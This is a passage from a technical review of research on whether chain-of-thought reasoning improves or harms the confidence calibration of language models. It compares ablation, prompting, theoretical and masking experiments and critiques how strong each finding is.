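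The researchers fitted a straight line to the 11 readings for each model. On TriviaQA, the reasoning models' ECE fell by 0.005 to 0.016 with each additional tenth of the chain, and their AUROC rose by 0.005 to 0.026. Most of these trends were statistically significant. The ordinary models mostly showed no significant trend, and the significant trends they did show were towards worse calibration. On NonambigQA, the ordinary models' Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' view of chain-of-thought prompting, at least for linear reasoning.

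But some of the fall in ECE came from rising accuracy. GLM-Z1's accuracy on TriviaQA rose by 0.009 per tenth while its ECE fell by 0.016, so more than half of the fall would have happened even if confidence hadn't changed. The figures for R1-Distill-Qwen are 0.003 and 0.007. The rise in AUROC is better evidence, because higher accuracy doesn't automatically raise AUROC. The significance tests probably make the trends look more certain than they are, since neighbouring readings come from the same questions and mostly the same text.

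### Cutting out hedges and alternatives

Yoon and colleagues tested which part of slow thinking matters by editing R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning chains and having the model answer from the edited text. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did most of the editing. In one version it removed hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" but kept the detours. In another it removed alternatives and backtracking and kept only the steps that supported the final answer. For example, one original chain, about which country awards the Order of the Elephant, starts with Denmark as the likely answer, goes through Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway, and returns to Denmark. The version without alternatives or backtracking goes directly to Denmark.

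| Chain of thought | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the model's assessment of its confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No chain | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

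Yoon and colleagues conclude that exploring alternatives and backtracking contribute most to calibration, while explicit reasoning about confidence contributes little. But the rise in ECE on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161 overstates the role of alternatives, because the instructions for the straight-line version also told GPT-4.1 to delete every hedge. GPT-4.1 received only the part of each chain before the reasoning model assessed its confidence, so the right starting point is probably 0.063. From there, deleting the hedges raised ECE by 0.046, and deleting the alternatives as well raised it by another 0.052. On NonambigQA the two increases were 0.075 and 0.079, so the hedges account for nearly half of the total increase on each dataset.

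The effects on AUROC were different. Without hedges, the model almost always stated 95% or 65% confidence on TriviaQA, but its 95% answers were generally right and its 65% answers generally wrong, so AUROC rose to 0.837. Removing the alternatives as well lowered it to 0.734. Hedges seem to lower confidence overall, while alternatives seem to help the model identify which answers to doubt.

The straight-line chains also differ from ordinary straight-line reasoning, because GPT-4.1 had the final answer and kept only what supported it. With these one-sided chains, R1-Distill-Qwen was more accurate on TriviaQA than with no chain at all (0.731 against 0.697), but its ECE was slightly higher. Seeing only the evidence for one answer might make a person overconfident too. The experiment is good evidence that deleting counter-evidence from the text makes a model overconfident, but weaker evidence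 about a model that never looked for counter-evidence.

### Three slow-thinking examples in the prompt

The remaining experiment used in-context learning in the strict sense, with no change to the models' weights. Yoon and colleagues randomly picked three of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning chains, from TriviaQA questions outside the test set, and put them in the prompts of three ordinary models. If the ordinary models' calibration improved, the benefit of slow thinking could not depend entirely on the special training of reasoning models.

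Stated confidence became more accurate on both datasets and all three measures. For GLM-4-32B on TriviaQA, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Qwen2.5-32B's ECE on NonambigQA fell from 0.309 to 0.269 even though its answer accuracy fell from 0.511 to 0.481, so greater answer accuracy can't explain that improvement.

The baseline prompt evidently contained no examples. All 24 baseline figures are identical to the appendix's figures for a two-turn prompt, which asks the model to solve the question in the first turn and to assess and state its confidence in the second. The table adds results for the ordinary one-turn prompt. Each cell lists the results for the one-turn prompt, the two-turn prompt, and the prompt with three slow-thinking examples, in that order.

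| Model and dataset | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, TriviaQA | 0.718, 0.709, 0.709 | 0.129, 0.135, 0.091 | 0.769, 0.714, 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, NonambigQA | 0.517, 0.511, 0.481 | 0.297, 0.309, 0.269 | 0.720, 0.658, 0.696 |
| GLM-4-32B, TriviaQA | 0.814, 0.783, 0.800 | 0.084, 0.150, 0.029 | 0.675, 0.631, 0.796 |
| GLM-4-32B, NonambigQA | 0.640, 0.596, 0.622 | 0.246, 0.338, 0.126 | 0.643, 0.573, 0.715 |
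| EXAONE-3.5-32B, TriviaQA | 0.715, 0.728, 0.708 | 0.130, 0.118, 0.096 | 0.749, 0.712, 0.798 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B, NonambigQA | 0.511, 0.519, 0.500 | 0.302, 0.326, 0.279 | 0.721, 0.670, 0.759 |

The two-turn prompt is a sensible baseline if the prompt with examples also used two turns, but it makes the improvement for GLM-4 look larger. Switching from the one-turn prompt to the slow-thinking examples lowers GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA by 0.055, less than half of the reported 0.121. Compared with the one-turn prompt, the examples still lowered ECE in all six cases and raised AUROC in five. The exception is Qwen2.5-32B on NonambigQA, where AUROC fell from 0.720 to 0.696.

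A more serious problem is that the experiment added examples and slow thinking at the same time. Zhang and colleagues found that a single example, with no reasoning in it, could change a model's confidence a great deal. Separating the two effects would require a third prompt with three straight-line chains for the same questions. Without it, Yoon and colleagues make too strong a claim when they say the test succeeds in "fully isolating slow thinking," in the abstract of the version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

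The ordinary models might also have copied the examples' range of confidence. Yoon and colleagues do not specify whether the three examples ended with a stated confidence. If they ended with a moderate one, a model could have learned to state lower values without getting better at judging its answers. Lowering every confidence by the same amount reduces the ECE of an overconfident model but leaves AUROC unchanged, because the ranking stays the same. AUROC rose in all six cases relative to the two-turn prompt, so a uniform shift can't be the whole explanation.

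A model that simply copied a fixed confidence range would state the same average confidence on both datasets, so average confidence gives another way to check for copying. It equals accuracy plus ECE, assuming again that the models were overconfident in every bin. With the two-turn prompt, GLM-4's average confidence was 0.933 on TriviaQA and 0.934 on NonambigQA, although it got far fewer of the NonambigQA questions right. With the examples, it was 0.829 and 0.748. The other two models' confidence also fell more from TriviaQA to NonambigQA with the examples, by 0.050 instead of 0.024 for Qwen2.5 and by 0.025 instead of 0.001 for EXAONE-3.5. These drops are still small compared with the fall in accuracy, which was about 0.2 for each model.

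The model could still be copying the examples in a subtler way. A model that gives 95% confidence for nearly every answer produces many ties, which limit its AUROC. Examples that use the middle of the scale could show it how to express uncertainty it already had, raising AUROC without slow reasoning. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found that models adopt the reasoning style of the examples they see, so they might well adopt a way of expressing uncertainty too. Testing the same prompt with straight-line chains and identical stated confidences would show whether slow reasoning is needed for the improvement.

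An independent test of the slow-thinking prompt had mixed results. *EpiCaR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) used the prompt as a baseline for its own training method and tested six Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models on competition mathematics. ECE fell for four of the six and rose for two. For Qwen-3-8B, ECE fell from 0.196 to 0.134 and accuracy rose from 45.9% to 55.2%, but AUROC fell from 0.727 to 0.673. For Qwen-3-4B, ECE rose from 0.093 to 0.275 and accuracy fell from 40.7% to 28.0%, but AUROC rose from 0.676 to 0.755. Llama-3-3B did worse on all three measures.

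These results do not directly contradict Yoon and colleagues. Yeom and colleagues measured confidence by the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct, not by a confidence class that the model stated. Their models also had at most 8 billion parameters, and Yoon and colleagues report that the advantage of slow thinking grows with model size. But the results show that adding slow-thinking examples to a prompt does not reliably improve calibration.

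### Reasoning before answering simple questions

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, also found that reasoning makes stated confidence more accurate on questions that need little reasoning, and they proposed an explanation. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-32B 270 open questions from five datasets, nearly half of them simple questions of fact. They held the model's reasoning to a fixed length, adding "Wait" if it tried to stop early and cutting it off at the limit. The model then gave its answer with a confidence from 0% to 100%.

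For comparison, they sampled ten answers without reasoning, grouped them by meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups. This measure, called semantic entropy, is related to agreement confidence and is low when most of the answers agree.

| Questions | Method | Average tokens | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 16 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Facts | Stated confidence, about 200 tokens of reasoning | 223 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
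| Facts | Semantic entropy of ten answers | 177 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | Stated confidence, about 200 tokens of reasoning | 222 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | Semantic entropy of ten answers | 241 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

On the factual questions, reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged but raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.66 to 0.84, close to that of semantic entropy with similar compute. On mathematics, reasoning more than doubled accuracy, but semantic entropy kept a clear lead in AUROC, and stated confidence came close to it only after about 3,500 tokens. Yoon and colleagues, by contrast, found that forcing reasoning models to think for longer did not necessarily improve calibration further.

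Podolak and Verma measured discrimination, not calibration, and the model remained badly overconfident. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, its accuracy over all 270 questions reached 63%, and it stated about 95% on right answers and about 80% on wrong ones. Its average confidence was therefore roughly

$$0.63 \times 0.95 + 0.37 \times 0.80 \approx 0.89$$

The gap between that figure and the model's accuracy means its ECE is at least 0.26. A user could rank its answers fairly well by stated confidence, but could not assume that answers given at "80%" are right 80% of the time.

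Podolak and Verma argue that the model has no inner estimate of its uncertainty to report. By reasoning, it effectively samples from its possible answers, and its stated confidence summarises how much those answers disagreed. To test this, they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read only the chain of thought and predict which answer R1-Distill-Qwen would give. The entropy of that prediction identified wrong answers almost as well as R1-Distill-Qwen's stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.841 against 0.851 after 3,400 tokens. They infer that nearly all of the confidence signal is in the reasoning text.

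That inference is too strong. The rank correlation between the two signals was only 0.57, so they often differed on which answers were doubtful. The prompt that listed GPT-4o-mini's options also asked for the correct answer to be included, even if the chain had never mentioned it. A wrong chain could then have one more plausible option than a right one, and GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge might shift some probability towards the correct answer. Both effects would raise the entropy for wrong answers and exaggerate how much the chain reveals. Even without reasoning, stated confidence on factual questions had an AUROC of 0.66, so the model already had some information about its uncertainty.

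More recent work suggests that models may have an inner estimate. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and two other reasoning models of the same size. For each model, they calculated the average difference between its internal activations when it stated high confidence and when it stated low confidence, and called this a "confidence direction". Subtracting this direction from R1-Distill-Qwen's activations lowered its stated confidence by 5.2 points on a scale from 0 to 9 and raised the probability that its next word would be one such as "Wait" or "But" by 0.40. The model therefore has an internal signal that affects both the confidence it states and its tendency to backtrack.

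They also found that in 88% of its chains, R1-Distill-Qwen proposed only one distinct answer, which it repeated 4.7 times on average. This fits poorly with the view that reasoning works like drawing many different answers, but it isn't decisive. The researchers did not count tentative guesses as proposals, so an option like Pericles, raised and then dismissed, would not appear in the figures. They also extracted the confidence direction after the model had reasoned its way to an answer, so the internal signal could itself be a product of the reasoning. In that case, Podolak and Verma would still be right that a model has to reason before its stated confidence is very informative.

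## The case that calibration comes from pretraining and reasoning breaks it

Nobody trains a base model to judge how often its answers are right, so any calibration on open questions must be a by-product of learning to predict text. Nakkiran and colleagues have a theory of how this happens. It predicts calibrated agreement confidence in base models that answer directly, but gives no reason to expect it once developers tune a model with rewards or a user asks for reasoning on hard problems. The researchers prove the central theorem but only conjecture that it applies to real models. Their experiments support the conjecture well for direct answers and more narrowly for reasoning, which they tested only on mathematics.

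### Grouping answers by meaning

The theory describes the grouping behind agreement confidence with a function B, which takes a question x and a complete response z and assigns the response to a group. A page of working that ends in 9 goes into the same group as a bare "9". The probability of group k is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses in it:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z \,:\, B(x,z)=k} P(z \mid x)$$

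The largest group is the model's answer, and agreement confidence is an estimate of that answer's probability, based on samples. For short answers and worked solutions in mathematics, the researchers extracted the final answer by matching text patterns. They used Qwen3-14B, an instruction-tuned model, to reduce other responses to short answers. For trivia, they also used it to judge which answers meant the same thing.

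B could group responses by length or language instead of meaning, and a model could be calibrated for one grouping but not another. The theory therefore has to explain why a model should be calibrated when responses are grouped by meaning, even though pretraining never uses that grouping.

### A model that is 70% confident and 60% accurate

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. On a question with a known answer, the loss is low if the model gave that answer a high probability.

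Take a model that is 70% confident on a certain set of questions but right on only 60% of them. One rule would improve it. Whenever its confidence is 70%, multiply the probability of every response in the largest group by 0.643, then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The largest group now has a probability of

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.643}{0.7 \times 0.643 + 0.3} = \frac{0.45}{0.75} = 0.6$$

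On the 60% of questions where the largest group is right, the rule multiplies the probability of the correct response by 0.6/0.7, which raises the loss. On the other 40% it multiplies that probability by 0.4/0.3, which lowers the loss. The average change is

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.4} \approx 0.092 - 0.115 = -0.023$$

So the rule lowers the loss, and it does so without any information about which particular questions the model gets wrong.

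The same calculation works for any confidence c, accuracy a and multiplier s. The average loss changes by

$$\Delta L(s) = \ln(1 - c + cs) - a \ln s$$

and is lowest when

$$s = \frac{a(1-c)}{c(1-a)}$$

This multiplier is 1, meaning no change, exactly when a = c. The theorem extends this result to all confidence levels. A model is perfectly calibrated for a grouping B if and only if no rule of this kind, with a separate multiplier for each confidence level, would lower the model's average loss on the test questions. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this for every model, grouping and set of questions. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated if and only if such rules can barely lower its loss.

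The idea comes from work on ordinary classifiers. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan, Nakkiran and colleagues (2023) showed that a classifier is nearly calibrated if and only if no smooth adjustment of its predictions would reduce its loss much. The newer theorem extends this result from single labels to whole texts.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler argument based on a single adjustment, which multiplies the probability of every text above some probability threshold by the same factor. If that adjustment would lower the loss, training has not reached even a local minimum. This gives a weaker kind of calibration, because it involves only one threshold and does not group texts by meaning.

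### Whether training finds the improvement

The theorem doesn't show that any real model is calibrated. To reach that conclusion, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds every improvement of this kind that is easy for the model to learn. They cite a 2024 theorem by Błasiok, Nakkiran and others as partial support. Under that theorem, if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then none of those adjustments can improve a somewhat larger network that has the lowest loss available to it. Nobody can guarantee that training a large language model reaches that lowest loss.

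Training practice also makes the assumption plausible. Developers of language models watch the loss on text held out from training and stop before it rises. People who train image classifiers care more about accuracy and often continue after the held-out loss starts to rise. This difference could explain why some image classifiers are severely overconfident, while the base models in the experiments were not when they answered directly.

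However, the reduction in loss from correcting an error shrinks roughly with the square of the error's size. If a model's accuracy is 60%, lowering its confidence from 70% to 60% reduces the loss by 0.023 per question, but lowering it from 62% to 60% reduces the loss by only 0.0008. The assumption is therefore a better reason to expect no large errors than no small ones.

### Predicting the answer before the first token

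A language model can't adjust the probability of a whole group directly. It writes one token at a time, so it has to make the change through its next-token probabilities. For each candidate token t, let g(t) be the probability that the response will end up in the largest group if t comes next. The adjusted probability of t is then proportional to

$$P(t \mid \text{text so far}) \times \bigl[1 + (s-1)\,g(t)\bigr]$$

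Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to the model could make this adjustment, given the values of g and the model's overall confidence.

Those values are easy to get for a direct answer. If the model answers the apple question with a bare number, the token "9" has a g of 1, so the rule multiplies its probability by 0.643, while "27" has a g of 0 and a multiplier of 1. If the model reasons first, its opening token might be "The" or "First", with g values of, say, 0.71 and 0.69. Their multipliers are then nearly the same, at 0.746 and 0.754. Nearly all of the adjustment has to come later, at the tokens where chains that lead to 9 diverge from chains that lead elsewhere. At each of these tokens, the model would have to estimate where every continuation leads. It would also need the share of all the chains it might have written that end in 9, because s depends on that share.

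The researchers turn this into a testable condition. They expect a base model to be calibrated if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. This doesn't require the model to have the right answer, so one can check the condition without an answer key. A question about the capital of France probably meets the condition, but a hard mathematics problem often won't, because the model has to work through the problem to get an answer. If it could predict the result beforehand, it would gain little from reasoning.

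This proof also covers less than the claim. It shows that a small circuit could represent the adjustment if the model had the right estimates, but it doesn't show that training would find that circuit. It also concerns estimates at every token, while the testable condition covers only the start of the response, which Nakkiran and colleagues consider the hardest point.

Independent work supports the idea that models often can't predict the answer their reasoning will reach. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations at each point in its reasoning. One of the 12 tasks was to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The probes did no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, when their accuracy rose above 90%. On simpler questions, the early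 activations gave a rough hint of the answer.

This evidence is indirect. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B in its thinking mode and a smaller model they had trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning, neither of which is a base model. They also probed for the answer that a single chain would reach, whereas the theory concerns the distribution of answers across many chains.

### The test on base and instruction-tuned models

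Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of open-ended questions:

- GSM8K, the grade-school word problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly competition-level mathematics
- TriviaQA
- SimpleQA, factual questions that its creators had selected to be hard for OpenAI's models

Every prompt contained five solved examples in the style the researchers wanted. "Concise" examples gave only a word, phrase or number, "sentence" examples gave a full sentence, and CoT examples showed the working. The researchers sampled the 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They used CoT prompts only on the two mathematics sets.

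Almost all the base models, whatever their size, were well calibrated when they answered directly in either style. Wording therefore made little difference, as the theory predicts for a model that can anticipate its answer but not its phrasing. With CoT prompts, these models were poorly calibrated on mathematics. Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated in all three styles, usually because they were overconfident.

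The table gives the calibration error (SmoothECE) of three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2.

| Model | Base: concise, sentence, CoT | Instruction-tuned: concise, sentence, CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018, 0.017, 0.230 | 0.941, 0.490, 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017, 0.031, 0.203 | 0.947, 0.507, 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030, 0.024, 0.202 | 0.951, 0.504, 0.154 |

The base models' results provide the matched comparison that Zhang and colleagues' experiment lacked, because only the style of answer changes while the model, the questions and the number of examples stay the same. For Qwen3-8B, calibration error was nearly seven times as high with CoT as with sentence answers, and twelve times as high as with concise answers. The difficulty of the mathematics can't be the whole cause, because the same model was well calibrated on the same problems when it answered immediately.

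The instruction-tuned models show the opposite pattern. For all three, reasoning gave the lowest error of any style, lower than the base model's error with reasoning. Part of the improvement may come from higher accuracy, which leaves less room for overconfidence. Still, the broad claim that reasoning breaks calibration fits the base models in this table much better than the instruction-tuned ones.

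The calibration errors above 0.94 for concise answers look suspicious. An overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed 1 − accuracy, so these models must have solved at most about 6% of the problems. Nakkiran and colleagues mention that Qwen models sometimes wrote out their reasoning even when asked for a bare answer, and that the team discarded concise responses that were too long. The remaining responses may have been unrepresentative, or the text matching may have misread some of them. The sentence results are safer to compare.

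### Why reasoning made base models underconfident

With CoT prompts, the base models were underconfident on both mathematics sets. On GSM8K, the most common answer was nearly always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples.

For example, suppose a model writes 50 chains for the apple question. Thirty end in 9, seven in 27, five in 49, three in −3, and the last five in five other numbers. The most common answer is right, with a confidence of 30/50, or 0.6. If the model has the same confidence on 100 problems and its most common answer is right on 97 of them, then

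$$\text{accuracy} - \text{average confidence} = 0.97 - 0.60 = 0.37$$

The calibration error is also 0.37, and all of it is underconfidence.

Occasional slips in long chains would be enough to produce this pattern. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, about 60% of its chains will be error-free ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). The faulty chains go wrong in different places and reach different numbers, so the right answer is still by far the most common. A confidence of 0.6 is then about right for the answer from a single chain, but far too low for the most common answer among 50 chains.

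The example also shows how much the theory depends on its conjectured part. If the model raised its confidence from 0.6 to 0.97 on these problems, its loss would fall by

$$0.97 \ln\frac{0.97}{0.6} + 0.03 \ln\frac{0.03}{0.4} \approx 0.39$$

per problem, about 17 times the saving in the 70% example. By the theorem, an improvement of this size must be available to a model so badly underconfident. The only explanation the theory offers for why pretraining missed it is that the model could not easily learn to make it, and nobody has proved that.

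Instruction-tuned models with CoT prompts were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. A user therefore can't correct the miscalibration by always raising or always lowering the models' confidence.

### Training on rewards and preferences

The theorem applies to models with low cross-entropy loss, and much instruction tuning pursues a different goal. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, one answer is right 60% of the time and its only rival 40% of the time. If a developer rewards right answers, and the model gives the first answer with probability q, its average reward is

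$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

The reward is highest at q = 1, so training pushes the model towards giving the same answer every time. Its agreement confidence would then be 100% and its accuracy 60%. Cross-entropy loss is lowest at q = 0.6, where the model is calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues checked this with three versions of Mistral-7B. The first was the base model. Other developers had made the second by fine-tuning the base model on example conversations with cross-entropy loss, and the third by training the second with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour the better of two responses. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This is good evidence that the training objective matters, but it comes from a single family of models.

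It fits an earlier result from OpenAI. Kalai and colleagues reprint plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

In their 2025 preprint, Nakkiran and colleagues blamed "RL instruction-tuning" for the damage. They changed this to "instruction-tuning procedures" in their abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The new wording covers DPO, which is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense. But it also seems to cover fine-tuning with cross-entropy loss, which did much less harm in their comparison.

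### Adapters that predict a model's own answers

The most direct test of the theory checks whether the models that can predict their own answers are also the ones that are calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues collected 50 answers to each GSM8K question in each of the three styles from Qwen2.5 base models in five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For every size and style, they trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights, to produce the model's final answers directly from the question. For CoT prompts, this meant predicting the final answers without generating the reasoning.

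They then measured how far the adapter's predictions were from the model's actual spread of answers on 2,000 questions not used in training. When the gap was small, the model was also well calibrated. The large gaps and large calibration errors came from the CoT prompts and from the smallest model's sentence answers.

This agrees with the theory, but the 15 results are weaker evidence than they appear. For concise answers, the adapter only has to copy what the model already does, so a small gap is almost guaranteed. The five CoT results mostly repeat the finding that reasoning goes with miscalibration, and some other property of long chains, such as accumulating slips, might cause both the large gaps and the miscalibration. The smallest model's sentence answers are stronger evidence because the adapter did badly and calibration was poor without any reasoning, as the theory would predict,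 but this is only one case.

### Where the theory makes no prediction

The theory gives a condition under which a base model should be calibrated, but a model that doesn't meet the condition may still be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues write that reasoning and instruction tuning "can" break calibration, and other kinds of training might produce it differently. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) found well-calibrated agreement confidence in instruction-tuned and reasoning models after long scientific reasoning. The theory doesn't rule out these results, but it doesn't explain them either.

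Reasoning also doesn't have to violate the condition. If a question is easy enough for the model to foresee its answer, a written explanation should not harm calibration. The experiments didn't test this because they included no CoT prompts on trivia, where Yoon and colleagues found some of their clearest benefits from slow thinking. All the prompts also contained five examples, so the results can't show whether the first example harms calibration, as Zhang and colleagues reported.

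The theory also assumes that the test questions resemble the training text and that the text usually gives the right answers. Suppose 70% of the passages on a topic repeat the same misconception. A model with the lowest possible loss would give that misconception a probability of 70%, even though it is false. Nakkiran and colleagues would therefore not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

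The theorem applies to the probabilities of a model's answers, not to the confidence the model states. A model could give the answer 9 in 60% of its responses while writing "I am 95% sure" in every one of them, and lowering the cross-entropy loss on the answers would not correct that statement. The researchers think some kinds of training might also calibrate stated confidence, but they did not investigate this.

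## Does the answer depend on how confidence is measured?

The answer depends largely on how confidence is measured. The three views rest on three different signals, and when researchers measure several of them on the same model and questions, written reasoning affects them differently. It raises answer-token probability almost regardless of whether the answer is right. In instruction-tuned models, it usually brings agreement confidence closer to accuracy. Its effect on a model's self-reported confidence varies from test to test.

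### Why written reasoning raises answer-token probability

As the apple question showed, answer-token probability can be near 1 even after a faulty chain. A numerical example makes clear what this does to average confidence. Suppose a model has a 0.8 chance of ending at 9 and a 0.2 chance of adding where it should subtract and ending at 49. In 80% of its chains the first step is "23 − 20 = 3", after which the chance of 9 is, say, 0.99. In the other 20% the first step is "23 + 20 = 43", after which the chance of 9 drops to 0.04 and the chance of 49 rises to 0.96. Averaged over the chains, the chance of 9 has not changed:

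$$0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.04 = 0.80$$

The average chance of reaching 9 stays at 0.80 however far the chains run, because the chance from any point is the average of the chances after each possible next step. But the answer-token probability measures confidence in whichever answer the chain reached, whether or not it is 9. That probability is 0.99 in most chains and 0.96 in the rest, so average confidence rises from 0.80 to 0.98 even though the model is no more accurate.

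Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this effect implicit answer conditioning. By the time the model writes its answer, its reasoning already implies that answer, so the next token is easy to predict. The probability the model assigns to the answer then mostly reflects how well the answer fits the reasoning.

### Three signals from the same vision-language models

Welch and colleagues tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They ran four instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on four datasets, with and without a chain-of-thought prompt:

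- OK-VQA, questions about photographs that need outside knowledge
- MathVista, mathematics with diagrams and charts
- MMMU-Pro-Vision, expert-level exam questions presented as images
- Oxford-IIIT Pet, naming the breed of a cat or dog, which served as a control because reasoning helps little with it

They calculated answer-token probability by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and measured agreement across ten sampled answers. For the third signal, self-reported confidence, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This differs from the stated confidence that Yoon and colleagues studied, because the model never states a number. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model also reasons about its confidence before it writes "yes" or "no", so the same conditioning could inflate this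 signal too.

Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which scores ranking. Imagine a user who discards answers one by one, least confident first, and plots the error rate among those that remain. If the confidence scores are useful, this curve falls faster than it would with random discarding. PRR compares that gain with the gain from a perfect ordering:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\text{area between the model's curve and the random curve}}{\text{area between the perfect curve and the random curve}}$$

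A PRR of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. Like AUROC, PRR depends little on accuracy. The table shows in how many of the 16 model-dataset pairs reasoning improved each signal, and gives one pair in detail.

| Signal | ECE improved | PRR improved | InternVL3-9B on MathVista, ECE without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0.047, 0.200 |
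| Self-reported confidence | 10 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 0.247, 0.243 |
| Agreement confidence | 16 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 0.179, 0.125 |

With reasoning, InternVL3-9B's single-answer accuracy on MathVista fell from 63.7% to 62.6%, and the PRR of its token probability fell from 0.747 to 0.153. Its majority answer was 66.0% accurate with and without reasoning, so better answers can't explain why its agreement confidence became better calibrated. Token probability without reasoning was still the best-calibrated signal for this model and benchmark, and it requires one short answer instead of ten long ones.

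How reasoning affected the calibration of self-reported confidence depended on the type of question. Reasoning improved ECE for all four models on both MathVista and MMMU-Pro-Vision. On OK-VQA, it worsened ECE and lowered accuracy for all four. On the pet photographs, ECE improved for two models and worsened for two.

On the pet photographs, reasoning improved agreement's calibration but made it a worse guide to which breed labels a user should check. Its ECE fell, as it did on the other datasets, but its PRR also fell for all four models (from 0.525 to 0.264 for Qwen3-VL-8B). Welch and colleagues conclude that agreement remains reliable under reasoning across all their datasets. That is fair for calibration and for the other three datasets, but too generous for PRR on the pet photographs, which are the control.

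They also compared Qwen3-VL-8B with a version trained to reason by default. Their results for this pair convert into AUROC, because they report a measure called AUGRC, the share of answers that are both accepted and wrong, averaged over all possible cut-offs. If a is accuracy and e = 1 − a, then

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = e\left[a\,(1-\mathrm{AUROC}) + \tfrac{e}{2}\right]$$

On MathVista, the AUROC of token probability is about 0.67 without reasoning, 0.61 with a chain-of-thought prompt and 0.46 for the reasoning model, which is slightly worse than guessing. The AUROC of agreement is 0.64, 0.83 and 0.88 in the same order. The reasoning model differs from the other version in training as well as in how much it writes, so the change from the chain-of-thought prompt to the reasoning model is weaker evidence about reasoning itself.

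### Masking the answer inside the chain

If implicit answer conditioning is the cause, removing the answer from the chain should make the token probability a more reliable measure of confidence. Welch and colleagues masked every occurrence of the predicted answer in Qwen3-VL-8B's chains on OK-VQA, then recomputed the probability of the same final answer, so accuracy couldn't change. As a control, they masked an equal number of random tokens.

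| Text before the answer | PRR on OK-VQA | PRR on MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No chain | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Original chain | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Chain with the answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Chain with random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer recovered 94% of the lost PRR, compared with 19% for random masking. On MathVista, masking the answer recovered only about a fifth. This may be because the remaining text can still imply the answer, as "3 + 6" does when the 9 in "3 + 6 = 9" is masked. But the control shows that masking also damages mathematical working, so either effect could explain the MathVista result.

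Other checks support this conclusion. Token probability was higher when the chain mentioned the answer more often, even among wrong answers. Confidence was lower after longer chains, which rules out length as the source of the inflation. When the researchers had Qwen3-VL-8B reason and answer repeatedly in one conversation, its answer-token probability was close to 1 from the second round on.

According to Welch and colleagues, the characteristic sign of the effect is that confidence rises by about the same amount for right and wrong answers. A perfectly uniform rise would leave the ranking, and therefore PRR, unchanged, but the ranking gets worse because probability cannot exceed 1. A right answer at 0.9 can gain at most 0.1, while a wrong one at 0.5 can gain nearly 0.5, so the scores bunch together near 1 and small differences in wording can decide their order.

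### The same inflation in text-only models

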